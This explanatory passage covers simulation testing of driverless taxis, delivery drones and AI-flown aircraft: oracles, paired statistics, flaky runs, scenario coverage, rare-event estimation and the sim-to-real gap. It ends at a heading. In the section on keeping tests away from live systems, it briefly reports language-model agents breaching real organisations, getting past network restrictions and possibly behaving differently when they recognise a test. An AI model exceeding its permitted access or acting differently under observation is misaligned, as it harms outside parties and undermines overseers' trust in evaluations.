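A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run passes or fails. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) used a simple one to test lane-keeping networks for cars on automatically generated roads. A run passed if the car stayed in the right-hand lane until the last point of the road.

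Most driving has no single right answer. A taxi that meets a scooter rider can brake, or slow down and steer around the rider, and both may be perfectly safe. Engineers therefore measure how close the run came to an accident. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing:

TTC = d / Δv

The harness computes the time to collision at every step and keeps the lowest value, which must stay above a limit. For example, if a gap of 20 metres is closing at 8 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds.

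A pass/fail limit hides the size of a change. Suppose the harness fails any run in which the time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds. If the lowest value falls from 1.6 seconds with the old version to 1.4 with the new one, the harness reports a new failure. If it falls from 4 seconds to 1.6, the harness reports no change, although the taxi now comes much closer to hitting someone. It makes sense to keep the raw values and look for large drops even among runs that pass. The rule also needs some measure of progress, because a taxi that never leaves the kerb can pass the safety check without completing its trip.

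Metamorphic tests run the same version twice, with a change whose effect engineers can predict, and check the relation between the two results, so engineers don't need to know the right answer for either run. For example, if they turn the drone's square route by 90 degrees, the flight should turn by 90 degrees and otherwise look the same. Adding fog should not make a taxi drive faster. PX4's simulator applies a related idea by placing the drone slightly away from the origin of the virtual world, because PX4's developers found that this can expose common coding mistakes.

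The predicted relation has to be true, and it is easy to choose one that isn't. Turning the route but not the wind gives the drone a different task, and mirroring a street puts the traffic on the wrong side of the road. A metamorphic test also misses any error that occurs in both runs. If the taxi fails to detect the rider in both clear air and fog, it drives at the same speed both times and passes the test.

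The old version provides a third kind of oracle. The harness runs both versions through the same situation and reports any difference above a set size. This works even where nobody has written down what should happen, and it is good at finding side effects. But it treats all of the old version's behaviour as correct, including the bad behaviour, and some of the differences are changes the company wanted. A person has to decide which differences are faults.

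### Counting what the update fixed and what it broke

Suppose the delivery company runs both versions through 10,000 scenarios. The old version fails 120 and the new one fails 100. Those totals suggest a modest improvement. Matching the results scenario by scenario gives a fuller picture:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,840 | 40 | 9,880 |
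| Old version fails | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The update fixed 60 scenarios and broke 40 that used to work. The other 9,900 gave the same result both times, so they contain no evidence about which version is better. If the update made no overall difference, each of the 100 changed scenarios would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like 100 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, measures how far the outcome is from an even split. With b fixed scenarios and c broken ones:

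z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2

An even split would be 50 fixes, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 fixes is two standard deviations away. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time, which is borderline evidence that the new version fails fewer of these scenarios. If the engineers had tested each version on its own set of 10,000 scenarios and got the same totals, the gap would have been only about 1.4 standard deviations, because the two sets could have differed in difficulty.

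The test assumes that the scenarios are independent, but simulated ones often aren't. Engineers often make ten variants of one situation with slightly different speeds or lighting. If all ten variants of each situation pass or fail together, the company has only 6 independent fixes and 4 independent breaks, and z drops to 0.63.

Even a very high z would not show that the update is safe, because the test only compares the number of fixes with the number of breaks. The 40 broken scenarios deserve more attention than the net gain of 20 because they are new faults that the update would bring into service. The operators know the old version's weak spots and may have rules to avoid them, such as no deliveries in strong wind, but they have no such rules for the new faults. Severity also matters, as it does for a perception model's negative flips. If the 60 fixes stop drones from circling too long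 before landing, but the 40 breaks make drones land while someone is on the pad, the update is plainly worse.

How often each scenario occurs also matters, but the harness counts each one once, whether it happens daily or once in ten years. If each fixed scenario comes up once in a million flights and each broken one comes up three times, the update prevents 60 failures per million flights and causes 120. The usefulness of the test therefore depends on how the company chose the 10,000 scenarios, which the next section covers.

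For each scenario on the list of 40, an engineer can put the two logs side by side and find the first moment at which the motor commands differ, because lockstep gives both logs the same timestamps. That moment often leads to the cause, which several failures may share. Some failures will come from faults in the harness or the simulator. After the developers correct the faults in the update itself, the harness needs to run all 10,000 scenarios again on the new build, since a correction can break things as easily as any other update.

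### When the same test gives different results

The table assumes that a version would get the same result if it ran the scenario again, but simulators don't always give repeatable results. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish this non-determinism, also called flakiness, from the reality gap. A simulator could match reality badly and still give the same result every time.

Random numbers are the easiest cause to deal with, since the harness can use the same seed in every run. Timing is harder. In *Lockstep implementation in Gazebo*, an undated post on the PX4 forum, a developer simulating a fleet of drones reported that the autopilots fell out of step with the simulator as their number grew. He was using Gazebo, a newer simulator that lacked lockstep at the time. PX4's current documentation describes its simulators as running in lockstep, but software outside the loop can still have timing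 problems. Another forum thread, *MAVROS Time Sync issues with SITL Gazebo LockStep*, concerns a program that connects PX4 to other robot software and keeps its own time. The two lost synchronization when the computer was busy and the simulation lagged, so a test could fail because someone else was using the same machine.

Scenarios that pass or fail at random can make the table show changes that never happened. Suppose each version randomly fails a scenario one time in ten. The chance that the old version passes and the new one fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent, and the chance of the opposite is the same. With 400 such scenarios, the harness would report about 36 fixes and 36 breaks even if the two versions were identical.

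The company can measure how much results vary by chance by running the old version against itself. If two or three results in 10,000 change, nearly all of the 40 breaks are probably real. If 36 change from pass to fail and another 36 from fail to pass, the engineers can conclude little from the 40 breaks until they have repeated each scenario several times with both versions and compared the failure rates.

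Repeating only the failed tests and crossing off those that pass the second time gives the update extra chances to pass but none to fail. A fault that shows up one time in ten has a 73 per cent chance of staying hidden through three repeats (0.9³ = 0.729). Timing varies in real drones as well, so an intermittent failure in simulation can point to a real weakness, such as a drone dropping a parcel on one flight in ten.

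Engineers can also use a second simulator to deal with doubtful results. Biagiola and colleagues ran their lane-keeping tests in two simulators and reported a failure only when both agreed. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone, but those failures were in a third simulation, a digital twin of a one-sixteenth-scale model car, and not on a physical road. Requiring agreement also discards any real fault that only one of the simulators can show. That is reasonable when engineers have too many false alarms to investigate, but before releasing an update, they should at least re-examine a failure in either simulator.

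### New software between flights: the X-62A

A well-known example of rapid updates to flight software comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test whether AI agents trained in simulation could fly close-range air combat. One such agent had beaten an experienced pilot in a simulator in August 2020. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), agents from four organisations flew the real aircraft in December 2022 against opponents and with weapons that were both simulated. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving details.

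The following year, the agents flew against a real F-16 with a pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first test of its kind, and DefenseScoop (2024) dates the fights to September 2023. By then, engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, though a line count doesn't show how risky the changes were or how thoroughly the engineers tested them before the next flight.

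They could accept that pace because the aircraft's safety didn't rest on the new software alone. A specially trained pilot sits in the back seat and can shut off the autonomous systems at any moment, returning the jet to normal F-16 controls (Breaking Defense, 2023). The crews also began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to flying nose to nose, when the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision, so a pilot would have had hardly any time to notice a fault and react. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but 21 flights are far too few to show that failures are rare.

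Tests of the X-62A have since moved to live sensor data. In April 2026, an AI agent tracked a T-38 training jet with an infrared sensor and steered the X-62A into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights and notes that earlier tests used simulated target data. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) repeats the total, but neither account gives the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

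A parallel programme that month tested an outside supplier's agent and stricter safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the teams finished all ground testing for both programmes within three months, and that a new radar comes next. The safety rules may matter most for other fleets, because a driverless taxi or a delivery drone has no safety pilot on board to take over.

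### Keeping the test away from live systems

A simulated drone can cause real damage if its messages reach real equipment. The flight software in a software-in-the-loop test communicates with ground stations in the same way as a drone in the air, so an operator's screen could show an aircraft that doesn't exist. A faulty update could also send a wrong map to the whole fleet or alert the emergency services to a crash that didn't happen. PX4 reduces this risk by keeping its messages on the computer that runs the test unless a developer changes the setting. It also blocks the motors during hardware tests while the rest of the software runs normally. Taking the propellers off first protects against a fault in that block, which is itself software.

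A proper sandbox isolates the tested software instead of relying on it to respect such settings. Engineers put it on a separate network, leave out any passwords that work on live systems, and replace the fleet's servers with dummies. Before each session, they can check that live addresses are unreachable. The dummies add a small reality gap, because a fake map server that always responds at once won't show what the update does when the real one is slow.

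In 2026, isolation failed badly at two AI laboratories that were testing language-model agents, which can write programs and use computer networks. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the breaches of real organisations to misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the company's own agents probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

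Both laboratories stopped some of their work afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a two-week pause in part of its training. After another agent got past network restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models until it had more safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

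Language-model agents may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so sandbox tests without failures are weaker evidence of how they will behave in live use than they would be for an ordinary flight controller.

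## How test scenarios are chosen and what coverage means

A comparison of an old and a new version covers only the situations that engineers put into the harness. If none of the delivery company's 10,000 scenarios includes a washing line, a clean result can't show that the updated drone avoids washing lines. Engineers have to choose the situations and then judge how much of the real world their choice leaves out.

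### Where scenarios come from

Recorded drives are the most obvious source of test scenarios. They show how often different behaviour occurs on real roads, but nearly all of it is uneventful, so a random sample contains few encounters that could go wrong. Crash reports have the opposite bias, since every one describes something dangerous. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) bases an automated search on them. But most crash reports describe human drivers' mistakes, and automated cars can make different ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a finding that over 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

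Experts can fill some of the gaps by listing the skills a driver needs, as a driving examiner does, but the list will contain only what they thought of. Engineers can also vary a known scenario, such as by making the scooter rider faster or the street darker, or use a generative world model to produce a scene that no fleet has recorded. These variations and generated scenes are easy to produce, but they include no data on how often the situation happens, which engineers need to turn test failures into a crash rate.

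### From one scenario to thousands

Engineers describe a scenario with a few numbers so that they can vary it systematically. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated one. The automated car sets its own speed, so the testers controlled only the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds. Each pair of values is one test case.

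They rated each case by how hard the automated car would have to brake. In the simplest version of this calculation, which ignores reaction time, a car closing a gap d at a relative speed Δv has to brake at:

a = Δv² / (2d)

At 8 metres per second, a gap of 20 metres requires gentle braking of 1.6 m/s², while a gap of 5 metres requires 6.4 m/s², close to the limit of the taxi's tyres on a damp road. To find out which cases are realistic, the team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public set of recorded drives and looked at how hard people had braked. They left out the trivial and the impossible cases and sampled the rest, most densely where the risk was highest. This gave them 36 cases, which they ran three times each.

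The team tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving program, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. The program had no collisions in the cut-in cases, but it failed 8 of the 14 skills on the team's list. It hit pedestrians in 79 per cent of the runs in which they crossed away from a crosswalk.

A full grid is manageable with two parameters, but the taxi's encounter with the scooter could easily have ten, including the rider's speed, the crossing angle, the light and the rain. With ten values for each parameter, the grid has 10¹⁰ cases, which would take a single computer about 317 years to run at one second per case.

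A pairwise design needs far fewer tests because it requires only that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Two parameters with ten values each have 100 such pairs, so no design can manage with fewer than 100 tests. A simple recipe needs 121. Engineers number the tests with two counters, i and j, which both run from 0 to 10, and give parameter k (numbered 0 to 9) the value:

value = (i + k × j) mod 11

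Here "mod 11" means the remainder after dividing by 11. For any two parameters, every pair of remainders occurs in exactly one test. The remainders 0 to 9 stand for the ten values, and where a 10 appears, engineers can use any of the ten.

These 121 tests will expose any fault that always occurs when two particular chosen values are combined. They can easily miss a fault that needs three conditions, such as dusk, wet asphalt and a rider in dark clothes. Any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 121 tests cover at most 121 of them.

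### Searching for the most likely failure

Unlike a pairwise design, which fixes all its tests in advance, a search uses the result of each test to choose the next. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. If the search could choose any events, however unlikely, it would nearly always find a crash. For example, an oncoming car could swerve into the taxi at the last moment, which no update would prevent.

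Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Their search works as follows:

1. The simulator places two aircraft on courses that could bring them together, using a statistical model of real radar tracks.
2. At each step, the search algorithm chooses what the pilots do next, such as turning or climbing. It scores the logarithm of that action's probability, so an unusual manoeuvre costs more than a common one.
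3. If the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the run ends with a bonus. If they never get that close, the algorithm loses points according to how far apart they stayed.
4. The algorithm runs the encounter again with different choices, returning more often to those that have scored well.

For a run with actions x₁, x₂ and so on, the total is:

score = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + R (if it ends in a failure) or − d (if it does not)

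R is the bonus and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most probable one scores highest.

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters after 2,000 runs on each. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. One near-collision happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to an ACAS X instruction. The pilot instructed to climb was by then below the other aircraft and climbed towards it.

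Lee and colleagues also adapted the search to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was to replace. They ran two copies of the simulator, one for each system, from the same random seeds and rewarded the algorithm when only ACAS X failed. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17 to 54 per cent. The search still found near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, in 10 of 2,700 encounters. In some of them, ACAS X had warned the pilots later than TCAS did, which is a drawback of designing it to give fewer unnecessary alerts. The team judged all these cases to be very rare in practice. Random tests would probably have missed them and shown only the improvement.

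If a search finds no near-collision, either none is possible from that starting position or the algorithm missed one, as Lee and colleagues point out. The ranking by probability depends on the model of pilot behaviour. The simulator left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive, so the researchers considered some of the sudden manoeuvres even less likely than the model predicted.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. It replaced the original search algorithm with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which disturbances score well. This found failures that were more likely to occur, with less effort than the original algorithm.

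### Estimating a crash rate from exaggerated danger

Adaptive stress testing produces examples of failures but doesn't show how often they would happen. Importance sampling does, using a simulation that deliberately contains too many dangerous encounters. Engineers draw each encounter x from an artificial distribution q instead of the real one, p, and correct for the exaggeration by giving each run a weight:

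w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated crash probability is the sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a violent cut-in, and the updated taxi crashes in a fifth of those and in no other encounters. The true crash probability is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 0.00002 per encounter. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 encounters would contain about one violent cut-in and probably no crash. If the engineers make half of the encounters violent cut-ins, 10,000 runs produce about 1,000 crashes. Each crash is given a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the extra cut-ins. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, which matches the true probability, and its typical error is about 3 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need about 56 million runs, or about 5,600 times as many, to be as precise.

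The estimate can be badly wrong if the update fails in a way the engineers didn't expect. Suppose the updated system also crashes in one of every 10,000 ordinary encounters. The true crash probability is then six times as high, but there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary runs will contain such a crash. If none does, the engineers will report 0.00002 again, with the same apparent precision. This error is a particular risk with updates because the obvious way to choose q is to base it on the old version's known weaknesses. If q leaves out ordinary encounters altogether, adding more runs won't reveal the mistake.

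Choosing q by hand is impractical when dozens of simulated cars can each do something dangerous at any moment. Shuo Feng and colleagues therefore trained the surrounding cars to choose when to act dangerously. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the training left out long stretches of normal driving and kept the moments that demand a reaction, such as another driver running a red light. In 2023 the researchers reported that this "dense" reinforcement learning made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They tried it on a real automated car driving among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks.

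Liu, Feng and colleagues have since applied this kind of testing to Autoware in simulated city traffic. They estimate that it would crash once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The tests also exposed faults that the team had not been looking for, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers have corrected. A few thousand miles of ordinary simulation would reveal a crash rate this high, so accelerated testing is more useful for a taxi that already drives about as well as a person.

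The weights also depend on p, which is least certain for the rarest encounters. If violent cut-ins really happen once in 2,000 encounters, the crash probability in the example is five times the estimate, and the engineers won't notice unless they can compare the estimate with real results. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fitted to real traffic often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare behaviour badly. The paper proposes a formula with only one or two parameters that fits rare behaviour better.

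Liu and colleagues compared their simulated traffic with five years of Michigan crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile and the real ones 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ times. The rates are close, but the comparison only covers people driving among other people, who might behave differently around an automated car that stops unexpectedly at roundabouts.

### Coverage of code, requirements, conditions and traffic

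Engineers often report test coverage as a percentage, but these percentages can measure different things. Code coverage is the share of a program's instructions or branches that ran during the tests. It is useful for ordinary code, since a line that never ran is untested. It means little for a neural network, because every image typically goes through the same multiplications, so a single picture of an empty street can bring code coverage to 100 per cent.

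Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that the tests have checked. According to Favarò and colleagues, every requirement at Waymo has measurable checks. Staff analyse the risk of any requirement that hasn't passed and track those whose risk is above "Very Low". But because coverage counts only written requirements, it doesn't fall when one is missing from the list.

To measure coverage of the operational design domain, engineers divide the domain into classes of conditions, such as overtaking in rain on a two-lane road, and calculate the share of classes that the tests included. Coverage of real-world exposure weights each class by how often it occurs, so it measures the share of actual driving that falls into a tested class.

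The share of possible scenarios that a test suite covers can differ greatly from the share of driving it covers. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into detailed classes. The segments fell into only 26 per cent of the classes, leaving 3,702 empty. The study also described the segments by just four yes-or-no features, such as whether the car was overtaking, which give 16 possible combinations. Four of these combinations accounted for 95 per cent of the driving it observed. A company that tested only those four would cover 25 per cent of the combinations but 95 per cent of the simulated driving.

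A claim of 95 per cent coverage is hard to interpret without the list of conditions it is based on. If the list has 100 conditions, the tests included 95 of them. The system may have failed some of those tests, and the five missing conditions may be the most dangerous. A company can also raise the percentage without running another test, by merging a tested condition such as "scooter by day" and an untested one such as "scooter at dusk" into "scooter".

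Coverage can reach 100 per cent if it is measured against a suitable list. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes between whether a set of scenarios covers the operational design domain and whether it captures everything relevant in the recordings it came from. The paper reports 100 per cent coverage under certain conditions, using over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, all from one collection of motorway recordings. It leaves open how to measure whether the recordings themselves are complete.

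Liu and colleagues' 14 skills cover types of collision that made up 63.3 per cent of the crashes reported in one Michigan county in 2021. Each type includes many situations that the test cases don't, so a car with all 14 skills wouldn't necessarily avoid 63.3 per cent of crashes.

Measuring exposure also requires sorting many recordings. *SCOUT* (2025) automates this with a small model that uses signals the car's navigation software already computes. The small model was trained on labels from a larger vision-language model, which was itself trained on human annotations. On 90,000 real driving scenes, the small model kept most of the larger model's accuracy. Any remaining labeling errors also affect the coverage figure.

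### Estimating what the list leaves out

Engineers can estimate how often a fleet will meet something that isn't in its recordings. They sort a random sample of n encounters by kind and count the kinds that occur exactly once, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) writes as Φ₁. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is then:

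share of future encounters that will be of an unseen kind ≈ Φ₁ / n

If 40 encounters in a sample of 10,000 are the only ones of their kind, about 0.4 per cent of future encounters will be of kinds not yet seen. This is because an encounter picked at random from the sample has a 0.4 per cent chance of being of a kind not found among the other 9,999, and the next encounter on the road should be new about as often. Exposure coverage is therefore about 99.6 per cent. At that coverage, a fleet that has 50,000 encounters a day would still meet about 200 of an unseen kind on the first day.

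The main assumption is that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones. This would be false in a new city or a snowy winter, if electric unicycles suddenly became popular, or if an opponent looked for untested situations.

The encounters also have to be independent. If a single carnival causes 30 encounters with people in costume, the sample contains this kind of encounter 30 times instead of once. One-off events like this then don't count as singletons, so the estimate is too low.

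The result also depends on how engineers define a kind of encounter. If they sort everything into "vehicle" or "person", there will be no singletons and the estimate will be zero. If they record each rider's clothes and exact speed, almost every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100 per cent. It seems most useful to group encounters that the taxi should handle in the same way. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to include conditions that appear in the data, but too rarely for a trained model to handle them reliably. This stricter standard suits a retrained network, which may learn very little from a single example.

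*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability that the next test will show a new kind of failure, rather than just a new kind of encounter, since many of those are harmless. Developers might check this estimate every evening and stop testing once it is low enough, but each check is another chance to stop on a figure that is low only by luck. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the probability that remains valid however often developers check it. They tested the method on synthetic data and on records of AI agents writing software.

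After a software update, engineers can still use the sample of encounters, because it describes the streets, but they have to restart the record of failures, which describes the old version.

### The heavy tail

Rare situations may be so numerous that no practical amount of driving can reveal most of them. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, illustrates this with two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every problem they find.

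| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds found in a billion miles | nearly all | about 1 per cent |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | far more than a million miles | 1.01 million miles |

The right-hand column is an example of a heavy tail. Each kind of surprise is so rare that it adds very little risk by itself, but together they make up nearly all of the risk. A billion miles of testing improves this car by only 1 per cent.

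The Good-Turing estimate could help developers tell which case they are in. Both cases produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind appears several times. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear exactly once, so the estimate correctly predicts a new kind every 1.01 million miles.

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that ordinary things can form unfamiliar combinations. If a pedestrian is leaning on the pole of a stop sign, a taxi should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the taxi should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set will include people, poles and stop signs, but what the taxi should do depends on how they are combined. The number of combinations grows as quickly as the grid of test cases. Koopman also warns that retraining may not correct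 a known fault. He cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

Developers reply that large fleets and generated scenes leave fewer surprises undiscovered. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. That distance would reveal about 86 per cent of the kinds of surprise in Koopman's first case, but only 0.2 per cent in the second, where the tail is heavy. If the tail is heavy, generated scenes would have to reveal most of them. Waymo's examples of such scenes include a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

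In 2018, Koopman objected that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". That is less true now, because a world model fills in details that nobody specified, and simulated traffic can produce encounters that nobody scripted. But an engineer still has to think of unusual cases such as a person in a dinosaur costume. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on whether cars tested in generated scenes meet fewer surprises on the road. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that engineers can use road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, but warns against simply driving, waiting for a failure and fixing it.

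The best evidence for the developers' reply would be a steady fall in new kinds of dangerous situation per million miles, with the fleet in the same cities and the definition of a kind unchanged. Favarò and colleagues say that, before a release, Waymo reviews how often new scenarios with a high potential for injury turn up, but they don't publish the rate or a target for it.

Koopman thinks developers need to find enough rare cases that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than every one. He expects this to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. Until then, he argues, robotaxis will depend on remote staff for help in uncertain situations. Engineers can therefore also test an update by putting the taxi in a scene it has never encountered and checking whether it slows down and asks for help, even if it can't work out what to do. Koopman considers this far from solved, because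 trained networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

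## What side-by-side tests show about simulation and reality

The most direct check on a simulator is to run the same version of the driving software through the same situation twice, once in simulation and once with a real vehicle, and compare the results. These matched tests take a lot of track time, and testers can't stage a real head-on crash to match a simulated one, so the published experiments are small. Their results suggest that errors in simulated sensors change the outcome of a test more often than errors in simulated steering and braking do.

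### A model car tested in four ways

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports one of the most detailed comparisons made with a model car on an indoor track. The car has a camera and a depth sensor that works as a short-range lidar. The team built a digital twin of the car and its tracks, then tested the same driving software in four ways: software-in-the-loop (SiL), vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL), mixed reality with virtual obstacles in the real sensor data, and the real car with real obstacles.

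The tests covered two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, and it learned from 50 laps of the real laboratory track. The modular system groups nearby lidar points into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it.

The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches, where the car had plenty of time to react. The harder one had an obstacle in a bend and another just after it. The third course was in an unfamiliar room with a cluttered background, thinner lane markings and a different floor colour. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. The table shows how many runs failed:

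| System and course | Real car | SiL | ViL | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

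Software-in-the-loop (SiL) simulation agreed with the real car only when neither failed. All five failures it produced were false alarms, and it missed all seven of the real car's failures.

The false alarms probably came from the graphics. The end-to-end network was trained on real images, and the rendered ones looked quite different. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated obstacle images scored 0.21 against the real ones, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. ViL used a real car but the same rendered images as SiL, and it failed just as often.

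In the unfamiliar room, the error went the other way. The real car got little more than a third of the way round on average, while the simulated one always finished. The researchers think the twin's unchanging visuals hid whatever confused the network in the real room. The same graphics therefore made the network look worse than it was on one course and better on another, so a company can't correct the error by making all its pass limits stricter or looser.

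Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests every time. This was expected in the unfamiliar room, because the camera showed the real room, which caused the failures. The modular system on the harder course is a better test of the method, since the lidar had to detect virtual obstacles. In mixed reality, the system failed as often as in reality and hit obstacles at the same place, but it completed about 75 per cent of the track on average, compared with 62 per cent in reality. The average position error of the virtual obstacles in the lidar data also grew with distance, from 3 centimetres at a range of 40 centimetres to 12 centimetres at 160.

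### Tracing the failures to perception

The modular system's real-world failures on the harder course could have come from its perception or from the way the car moved. To find out which, the team bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions. The real car then completed all eight runs. Evidently the planner and steering were good enough, and the car had failed because the lidar software detected obstacles too late. SiL had missed this because its simulated lidar performed better than the real one.

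The comparison of driven paths supports this explanation. The team measured the gap between the simulated and real paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. The distance was 1.37 metres with perception switched on and 0.25 metres with exact obstacle positions.

The simulated car did not move accurately, however. With the same throttle commands, it travelled 30 per cent further than the real car, and the radius of its left turns was 45 per cent too small. Its right turns were much more accurate, perhaps because the twin had been calibrated only on right turns. These errors apparently did little harm because the driving software kept correcting the car's course. They would matter more in an emergency stop, when there is no time to correct the course.

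As expected with a real car, ViL removed nearly all the errors in movement. But its two failures on the harder course happened at a different obstacle from the real ones. The real car never failed when it had exact obstacle positions, so something in the ViL set-up may have caused these two failures, or they may be chance. Because ViL failed in a different place, comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that it was halfway between simulation and reality.

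The samples are also very small. If SiL and reality had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 and 4 of 8 would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The match between mixed reality and the real car is also weak evidence, because 4 failures in 8 runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16 to 84 per cent. The team kept repeating the real runs until at least four had succeeded, so the observed failure rate of one half depends partly on when they stopped. Repeated runs on one course with fixed obstacles also provide little evidence about other courses.

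The model car has almost no suspension, drives indoors and meets only stationary obstacles. A workstation ran the driving software in all four modes, so the results don't include any delays an onboard computer might cause. The researchers say their simulator's graphics are not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap between simulation and reality. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though of a different size.

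The researchers suggest using SiL for early tests, ViL to refine control and mixed reality to check perception. They also suggest repeating any SiL failures in ViL and mixed reality. That would be a good way to weed out false alarms, but it would not have caught the modular system's real failures, because SiL found no failures to repeat. A company should therefore also repeat a random sample of the tests that its update passed in SiL.

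### Full-size cars on test tracks

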